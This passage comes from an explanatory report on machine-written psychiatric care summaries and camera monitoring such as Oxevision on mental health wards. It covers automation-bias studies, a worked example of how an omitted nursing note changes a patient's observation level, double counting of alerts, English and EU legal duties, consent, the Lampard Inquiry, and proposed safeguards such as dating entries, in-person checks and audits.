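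A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the damage. All 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which were again wrong. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case that combined the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A traffic light might help with care summaries too, but only if the models behind it have access to the full notes, because they can't detect what a summary leaves out without them.

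Citations are the more common remedy, but checking them doesn't always prevent errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered on their own, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

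The dangerous cases were the 48 in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomise which answers seemed well supported. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its citations generously, so their belief that a citation supported the answer could be a result of being persuaded as well as a cause.

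A citation in a summary can be accurate and still mislead. If the summary mentions an alert but leaves out what the nurse found, the link still leads to a real alert at the stated time. A doctor who clicks on it will feel that she has checked the summary, even though she hasn't seen the nurse's findings.

Clinicians may not be able to tell when AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students. After using AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change, so a high rating didn't show whether the AI had helped or misled them.

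### How often this happens with a good tool

These experiments gave clinicians wrong advice far more often than a good tool would. They help estimate what happens when the advice is wrong, but the overall harm also depends on how often it is wrong. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted pathology, described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists adopted the wrong answer and became less accurate in 12 of those 120. That is a reassuringly small 0.2% of all readings, but about one in ten of the readings where the model was wrong.

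Trials in which the advice was not deliberately sabotaged have had mixed but mostly favourable results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, physicians with access to it made better decisions about managing patients but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether its opinion came first or second. Clinicians can't assume that the low error rates in pathology apply to psychiatric summaries, because the best available studies of those summaries found frequent errors, although they tested old models.

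### What psychiatrists notice in a summary

No known study has measured whether staff changed a patient's observation level or imposed a restriction after reading a machine-written psychiatric summary, though one may exist. More broadly, *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* noted in 2025 that little research had examined how generative AI could support decisions in mental health care.

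The experiment closest to this question asked psychiatrists for their opinions of summaries. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023), 83 psychiatrists and residents in Canada read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression. After each note, they saw a summary of it and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told half the participants that these came from AI and half that they came from the patient's psychiatrist, although everyone saw the same text. Two of the four summaries were bad, including one that omitted the side effects of the patient's medication and serious stresses in her life.

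| Average rating out of 5 | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 3.60 | 2.95 |
| Treatment recommendation | 3.37 | 1.80 |

Participants marked down bad summaries much less than bad recommendations. Maslej and colleagues suggest that poor summaries may have seemed less harmful, or that they are harder to recognise because psychiatrists can disagree about which details matter. Both explanations are worrying for a ward that uses summaries to decide on leave. These participants had just read the full note, so they were much more likely to notice a gap than a nurse who has read only the summary.

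The participants rated the same summaries about 0.4 points lower when they believed that AI had written them, so they were not too trusting of AI in general. But low ratings don't guarantee good decisions. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians rated wrong recommendations as less helpful and still chose worse drugs after seeing them.

### How a shower raises Maya's observation level

Suppose Maya is in her second week on the ward, with general checks once an hour. At 21:40 the camera system raises an alert because she has been in the bathroom for a long time. A nurse goes to her room and knocks, and Maya calls out that she is washing her hair. She comes out ten minutes later and they talk about her sister's next visit. The nurse writes all of this down and goes home at 07:30.

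The software then compiles a care summary for the eleven o'clock meeting. It includes the alert, leaves out what the nurse found, and adds a sentence from an old admission note:

> Prolonged time in bathroom overnight, alert raised. Has self-harmed in a ward bathroom.

Both statements are true, but the self-harm happened in 2019 and the summary omits the date. The team suspects Maya tried to harm herself last night in a place where she has done so before. They check on her every 15 minutes and cancel her afternoon out.

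The decision is reasonable given what they have read. The only staff member who could correct it is at home asleep. Maya could correct it too, but if she insists that she was only having a shower, she may sound as if she is hiding something.

The decision then becomes part of the record. Tomorrow's summary may include the team's decision to increase Maya's observation level because of concerns about the bathroom, with a citation to the meeting. A new doctor would see a judgement by experienced colleagues and have no reason to suspect that the concerns began with a shower.

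An omission from a summary can also lead a team to lower a patient's observation level. Suppose Maya is still on 15-minute checks a week later. On Sunday evening, a healthcare assistant notes that she has given her favourite jumper to another patient and said she won't need it. This comes near the end of a long entry about meals and visitors. Monday's summary leaves it out and describes a settled weekend in which Maya ate well, took her medication and denied thoughts of self-harm. The team reduces her checks to once an hour.

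She may have meant only that she expects to go home soon. But a nurse who knew about the jumper would have asked her, and the team didn't know about it. The team discussion is a much weaker safeguard if all five people at the meeting have read the same summary, because their opinions all rest on one source.

The team is also more likely to discover the error that lost Maya her leave, because she knows about it and can complain. Nobody complains about a remark that is missing from a summary, and if she comes to no harm, the team will never learn that they overlooked it.

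### Counting the same alert twice

The new doctor in the first example may make a further mistake by treating the alert and the summary as separate evidence. This is double counting, and its effect can be large. Suppose that 2% of patients like Maya will harm themselves within a stated period, and that an alert has a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds before the alert are 2 to 98, so

odds after the alert = 2/98 × 6 = 12/98, a probability of 11%

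If the doctor then reads about the alert in the summary and raises her estimate again by the same factor,

odds after counting it twice = 12/98 × 6 = 72/98, a probability of 42%

The doctor has learned nothing new between the two calculations. If the alert also raised Maya's computed risk score, she could count the alert a third time.

| How the doctor treats the alert | Odds | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
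| Knows that it was a shower | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| Counts it once, without the nurse's finding | 12 to 98 | 11% |
| Counts it in the alert and the summary | 72 to 98 | 42% |
| Counts it in the alert, the summary and the score | 432 to 98 | 82% |

In the first row, we assume that the nurse's visit fully explained the alert, so the risk returns to its starting value. With the invented benefits and burdens used earlier, a conversation was worthwhile when the risk was above 3.2%, and constant observation when it was above 25%. An estimate of 11% would therefore justify talking to Maya, while 42% would seem to justify constant observation.

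The correct likelihood ratio for a second piece of evidence takes the first into account:

likelihood ratio of the second item = chance of seeing it, given the first, if the event will happen / the same chance if it won't

Suppose the software copies 80% of alerts into the summary, whether or not the patient goes on to self-harm. An alert is then equally likely to appear in the summary for both groups, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing the alert repeated there doesn't change the estimated risk. A separate observation can change the estimate. Suppose a nurse notices at breakfast that Maya has stopped eating, and that among patients with the same alert, this is twice as common in those who will harm themselves. Her odds of self-harm then double from 12:98 to 24:98, and her risk rises from about 11% to about 20%.

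Few doctors do these sums at a ward meeting. They are more likely to get a general sense that several pieces of evidence agree, and different wording makes a shared source hard to recognise. The same event might be behind an alert log entry that reads "in bathroom, 14 minutes", a score shown as "elevated" and a summary that mentions "recent concerns about safety". The arithmetic shows how far wrong clinicians could go if they double counted, but not how often they do.

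Repetition can also reassure staff too much. Suppose Maya told a nurse only once that she had no thoughts of self-harm, and her answer halved the odds, lowering the risk from 2% to about 1%. If five later notes copy her answer and a doctor mistakes the six entries for separate conversations, the doctor would divide the odds by 64 and put the risk at about 0.03%. A summary that combines the entries into "consistently denies self-harm" would make this mistake very easy.

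### What clinicians miss without a summary

Without the summary, Maya's team would probably read a few recent entries and rely on the handover, rather than read several hundred pages of notes. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* estimates that about 80% of an electronic patient record is free text, which clinicians must search by hand when they write a discharge summary.

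Some reviewers of the American veterans' charts missed self-harm even though they were searching specifically for it, so a nurse with other patients to look after will surely miss more.

Clinicians' summaries also have gaps. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* reviews research that found conventional discharge reports are often incomplete or late. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, reviewers preferred the AI version in 25 of 70 cases. Some reviewers found that the clinicians' summaries in these cases lacked detail and context, and one clinician had left out something significant.

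A larger comparison was less favourable to AI. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, using reviewers who did not know which ones AI had written. They found the AI summaries about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. A hospital where doctors already write good summaries should probably keep having them do so. But on many wards nobody has time to write one for the morning handover, so the alternative to an AI summary is a quick look at the latest notes.

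Whether a summary helps therefore depends partly on how much its readers would have found without it. Suppose the record contains one important fact. Let s be the chance that the summary includes it, and v the chance that a clinician finds it in the notes when the summary has left it out. Then

chance of knowing the fact with a summary = s + (1 − s) × v

Suppose s is 75%, and clinicians who have a summary look through the notes so briefly that v is only 10%. The chance of knowing the fact is then 77.5%, much higher than the 30% a hurried nurse would have had without the summary, even though she now checks the notes less. This calculation leaves out the harm from misleading additions, such as Maya's undated incident, which a nurse who read only last night's notes would not have seen.

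If a psychiatrist would otherwise have read the whole record before deciding on leave, with a 90% chance of finding the fact, relying on the same summary lowers her chance of knowing it. The summary would have to include the fact 89% of the time to match her own reading. If she used the summary and still read the notes as carefully as before, her chance would rise to 97.5%, but the summary would save her no time.

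## What rules and safeguards apply?

A psychiatrist who cancels Maya's leave because of a misleading summary is still responsible for the decision. The hospital that chose the software and the company that supplied it may also be held responsible for their part.

### Who answers for a decision

Nurses and doctors in England answer to their professional regulators for their own conduct. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether a responsible body of similar clinicians would have accepted what the clinician did. A clinician who read a summary instead of several hundred pages of notes before a routine handover would probably pass that test, but one who put a patient in seclusion because of the same summary, without speaking to them first, might not. This is uncertain because courts have had little chance to rule on machine-written summaries.

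The hospital usually pays any compensation, because employers are liable for their staff's negligence at work. It also has its own duties. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* makes hospitals responsible for assessing the evidence before they buy a system, training everyone who uses it, including agency staff, and complying with data protection law. It also recommends that they get written assurances from the supplier. These might help a hospital recover money later, but it still owes its duties to the patient.

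Human rights law can also require a hospital to protect a patient from a real and immediate risk of suicide. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court found that a trust had breached this duty to Melanie Rabone, a voluntary patient who died after doctors agreed to two days' leave at home. One expert had put her risk at about 5% on the day she left. The judges considered everything staff knew about her, so the ruling doesn't make 5% a legal threshold. But a team that grants leave despite a high score should write down why, in case it has to explain the decision later. Refusing leave to everyone with a high score would be no safer legally, because patients also have a right to liberty.

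Suppliers are liable for defective products and broken contracts. UK law is unsettled on whether software alone counts as a product, but it does under a new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Lio says it doesn't tell hospitals how to use Oxevision, which leaves hospitals responsible for most of what happens after an alert.

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer for it |
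|---|---|
| A nurse resets an alert without visiting the patient | The nurse, and the hospital as employer |
| Nobody trained the nurse to use the system | The hospital |
| The hospital moves a tool to a different kind of ward without reassessing it | The hospital |
| A faulty update silences the alerts | The supplier, and the hospital if it had no backup plan |

### When the software is a medical device

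American law exempts decision-support software from the FDA's device rules if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record, and support a health professional's decisions. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

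A bedroom camera or a wristband fails the first condition. A risk score based on ten named facts is more likely to meet the last condition than one based on 384 unnamed numbers. A summary with links to its sources might also meet it, although a nurse with 90 seconds per patient has no time to open the links. The FDA recognises this problem in its guidance by treating urgency as a reason to regulate decision-support software.

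The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs an independent assessment. Some systems that infer emotions from the body are also high-risk, and these could include wristbands that predict distress. Suppliers of high-risk systems must keep logs, manage risks and design for human oversight. They must also help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since training didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice. The EU has postponed these duties, so hospitals can't yet rely on them. The Act doesn't apply to hospitals in England, though British suppliers have to follow it to sell in the EU.

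NHS England's guidance does not clearly cover care summaries. Its principles for monitoring tools and technology for patient safety exclude electronic patient records and record-keeping tools, though hospitals should still apply the principles where relevant. They are surely relevant to a summary that staff use to decide on leave. Separate NHS England guidance covers AI tools that record and write up conversations. NHS safety standards for health software require both the supplier and the hospital to identify hazards and record how they have reduced them, so a hospital should list omissions from summaries among the hazards.

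### What consent requires

Under NHS England's principles, staff should always ask for consent from a patient who has capacity, meaning the ability to understand and weigh the decision. If the patient lacks capacity, someone with legal authority can decide, such as the holder of a lasting power of attorney for health. If nobody has that authority, staff must work out what is in the patient's best interests, with family, carers or an advocate as appropriate. They must ask the patient again once capacity returns, which on an acute ward may happen within days.

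The patient's care plan must name the technology and explain why staff are using it, what happens to the data, when staff will review its use and how the patient can withdraw consent. The patient must get a copy. Because each decision is individual, NHS England tells hospitals never to apply a technology routinely to a whole ward, and warns that doing so could be unlawful. In its *Brief guide*, CQC also expects an individual care plan or risk assessment for each patient, and tells hospitals not to adopt contactless monitoring to cut staff numbers.

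NSUN (2025), a network of people who have used mental health services, called the principles vague and disappointing because they don't oblige trusts to do anything. This is a fair criticism of the advice on evidence, which lets a hospital buy a product with weak evidence if it proceeds with caution. NHS England recommends an independent trial before a full rollout for such products, but hospitals can easily ignore this advice. The sections on consent have more force because they rest on human rights, data protection and mental capacity law. A patient could challenge a breach in court, though few people on a psychiatric ward are in a position to do so.

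The principles are least clear about a patient like Loretta, who refused consent and says staff used the camera anyway. NHS England allows a hospital to interfere with one right to protect another if the interference is lawful, so staff might argue that saving a life outweighs privacy. They would need good evidence that the camera would protect this particular patient, which hospitals don't have. NHS England also cites a statement by the Restraint Reduction Network and the British Institute of Human Rights that technology used for surveillance is itself a restriction. If so, staff can't justify a camera simply as a way of avoiding restrictions.

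### Essex moves to opt-in

In 2025 an assurance review found only "limited assurance" about consent for Oxevision at EPUT, the Essex trust. Lampard Inquiry documents attribute the review to the audit firm TIAA. In March 2026 the ombudsman found in favour of Miss B. According to Stop Oxevision, the ombudsman ordered compensation and required EPUT to change its latest policy. After its rapid review, EPUT kept the system but switched to opt-in use, and commissioned a wider review.

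Under an opt-in policy, the camera stays off unless the patient agrees to it. This protects patients who are too frightened or unwell to object, and staff have to talk to the patient before they start monitoring. But consent on a ward is rarely completely free. A patient might agree because she thinks refusing will count against her when the team discusses leave. An advocate from outside the team could ask for her consent instead, and staff could promise in writing that refusing won't affect her leave. She would also need a way to check that the camera is off, because it looks much the same either way.

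A policy is hard to scrutinise if a trust doesn't disclose changes promptly. At the end of the week before a hearing, EPUT told the Lampard Inquiry that it had made "very substantial changes" to its use of Oxevision. BBC News' *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust* reports that lawyers had less than three working days to review them. The trust apologised.

### Should the cameras go?

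Campaigners and many of the bereaved families want Oxevision switched off. In December 2025 Stop Oxevision's barrister asked the Lampard Inquiry to recommend that EPUT safely stop using it in all bedrooms within three months and keep it off until the final report. Law firms representing other families, and the charity INQUEST, supported a halt at EPUT. NSUN's *the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* (2026) calls for the whole NHS to stop using it immediately. Nina Ali, a solicitor whose firm represents 120 victims, told the Press Association that the system is "intrusive, clinically ineffective and potentially unlawful" (Hits Radio, *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*).

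When the Inquiry's lead lawyer asked the company's Laura Cozens whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she replied, "Possibly, yes." She still defends the system as a help to staff. EPUT has decided to keep it, which suggests that the trust also sees some benefit, at least for patients who agree to it. NELFT, the London trust, reviewed the evidence and decided to remove the cameras.

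Studies have neither established a benefit nor ruled one out, so "clinically ineffective" overstates the evidence. That uncertainty is a poor reason to film someone who objects, but it could justify letting willing patients join a trial, provided they can stop at any time and still get every visit they would have had without the camera.

Hits Radio reports that lawyers for Stop Oxevision have asked the Information Commissioner's Office to investigate whether the system collects, processes and keeps patients' data lawfully. It does not report that an investigation has begun. The Information Commission replaced the Office on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026), so it presumably now handles the request. NHS England's principles limit the use of personal data from these systems to the patient's own care, unless the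 patient consents to another use or the hospital has another lawful basis. A supplier therefore can't assume that a patient's consent to monitoring also lets it use bedroom footage to train a model.

The Lampard Inquiry could make recommendations before its final report. Its chair, Kate Lampard, said in July that she shared some of the concerns about technology on wards and would decide on interim recommendations after more evidence in October (Lampard Inquiry, 2026). According to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026), her test is whether an issue "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". She also said the evidence on monitoring would be relevant to the whole country.

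The Lampard Inquiry began hearings on interim recommendations in Chelmsford on 5 October. Its *October 2026 Hearing* (2026) records that the chair let the health department and NHS England discuss possible recommendations with each other beforehand, which might help them respond quickly. She had probably not issued any by 6 November, when the newest item on the Inquiry's *Updates* page was its autumn newsletter. A public inquiry can't rule on civil or criminal liability. Hospitals would not be legally bound to follow her recommendations, but a hospital that ignored one would find that hard to justify after another death.

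### Testing before staff see the output

Hospitals can make these tools safer without waiting for the Inquiry. One safeguard is the trial run described earlier, in which staff don't see the model's scores. It gives a fairer count of false flags and shows whether a model performs worse in a new hospital. Researchers have tested models, including the suicide model that needed recalibration, on live data in roughly this way.

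A short test measures false flags much better than missed cases. Suppose a ward has one incident of self-harm a week and a hidden model detects nine of the 12 incidents in 12 weeks. Its sensitivity is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. Combining results from ten wards with the same number of incidents and the same detection rate would narrow the interval to between about 66% and 82%. Hospitals would therefore learn much more by pooling their results than by each relying on its own small test.

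Hiding camera alerts is harder to justify, because one of them might concern a patient who has collapsed. The ward would have to continue all its usual checks, and someone outside the ward team could watch the hidden alerts and call staff in an emergency. This would affect the results, but the added safety justifies it.

### Making summaries easier to check

Source links and dates help readers catch invented statements and old events presented as new. If Maya's summary had dated her self-harm in a ward bathroom to 2019, the team might have been less alarmed by the previous night's alert. The dermatology experiment suggests that links can also give false reassurance. NYU Langone plans to test its tool as a whole, and no known trial has tested whether links or dates change decisions about leave or observation. Adding dates takes almost no effort, though, so a ward has little reason to wait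 for a trial before doing so.

The Lampard Inquiry's team writes summaries to condense large amounts of information about individual deaths. The inquiry has a sensible rule that each family's full account remains the evidence. Lampard finds the summaries very helpful for identifying the main issues, but she also reads every account in full. Ward staff can't read everything about every patient, but they could use the summary to find the relevant notes, and the ward could require someone to read those notes before the team restricts a patient or lowers an observation level.

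Clinicians can also adopt the software's bias, and keeping observations separate from advice is meant to prevent this. The crisis-line experiment tentatively supports the idea, but nobody seems to have tested it on a ward. A summary could list what staff saw, what the patient said and what staff concluded, with a name and time for each, and leave out recommendations. The choice of observations can still push a reader towards a decision.

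### Seeing the patient before restricting them

An in-person check is probably the most valuable safeguard on a ward because it gives staff information the software doesn't have. Suppose 110 of 1,000 alerts come before self-harm, and a nurse who visits each patient correctly recognises 90% of those in danger and finds a harmless explanation for 90% of the others. The ward would then restrict 99 patients who were in danger and 89 who weren't, so 53% of its restrictions would follow true alerts, compared with 11% if it restricted every flagged patient. The nurse would wrongly feel reassured about the other 11 patients in danger, so a visit shouldn't automatically cancel every other precaution.

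These percentages are invented, and no known study has measured how much such a rule reduces restriction. Coercion fell in the Swiss checklist trial, which offers some indirect support. But the rule only works if staff follow it, and EPUT already had a similar one when Morgan-Rose Hart died.

The check should therefore be recorded. A nurse could log in at the patient's door and write down what the patient said, and the software could block any alert-based increase in observation level until this was done. In an emergency, staff should act first, but they will usually be with the patient already and can record their reasons afterwards.

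### Letting old flags expire

Old flags cause trouble when they keep reappearing in summaries and scores, as Maya's bathroom alert did. If she has a harmless alert every three days and the software keeps each one in her summary for 30 days, the summary will always list about ten. If alerts disappear after a day unless a nurse finds something worrying, the summary will usually list none. The full log should stay in the record so staff can look for patterns and investigators can check who responded.

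Different outputs should expire at different times. An alert is about a particular moment and should expire once a nurse has explained it. A 30-day risk score should expire after 30 days at most, and sooner if the patient's circumstances change. A past suicide attempt is part of the patient's history and shouldn't expire, but the summary should always give its date.

A restriction that staff impose because of a flag also needs an end time. Without one, the restriction could outlast the flag, particularly on wards where an observation level is harder to lower than to raise. No published study seems to have tested expiry in psychiatric care. A hospital that tries it should check whether any patient came to harm after a flag had expired.

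### A patient's right to correct the record

Under UK data protection law, people can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data. This helps with errors that clinicians may not recognise, such as a frightening remark attributed to the wrong person. It works less well for opinions. If a nurse wrote that a patient was manipulative, the hospital can argue that the note accurately records what the nurse thought. The patient could ask the hospital to add their own account beside the note, and a machine-written summary should then include both or neither.

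The legal process is also too slow for a ward, because an organisation normally has a month to respond and Maya may have gone home by then. A nurse could instead read her the main points of the summary before the eleven o'clock meeting and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. Maya would probably mention the shower. The Lampard Inquiry similarly invites the people and organisations formally involved in its work to comment on its case summaries.

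Checking the summary with the patient would take a few minutes, and staff would have to leave out some information, such as a worry that a relative had shared in confidence. Patients who are very unwell might dispute true statements or find the summary upsetting. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors patients would catch. Staff have to correct any errors patients find in the original notes too, or the next summary may repeat them.

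### Looking for what the software missed

If a summary leaves out an important fact, such as the remark about Maya's jumper, the hospital may never notice unless it checks. After each serious incident, an auditor should check whether the software flagged the patient and whether the summary included the important facts. The audit should also cover a random sample of patients who had no flag and no reported incident, because some of them may have harmed themselves without it being recorded.

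Hindsight makes it difficult to judge what a summary should have included. Once an auditor knows that a patient died, a remark about giving away a jumper looks like an obvious warning. A fairer method would be to mix records of patients who were harmed with records of patients who weren't, hide the outcomes and ask two people to mark what each summary should have included. A second reader helps because one reader can miss evidence, as some did in the American chart review of uncoded self-harm.

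That review showed that an audit can find cases missing from the codes, but it didn't test whether finding them made patients safer. Audits also take a lot of time. At three hours per record, a clinician would need 300 hours to check the summaries against 100 full records, and even if none had a serious omission, the true rate of such omissions could still be as high as 3%. A hospital should subtract audit time when it calculates how much time the summaries save.
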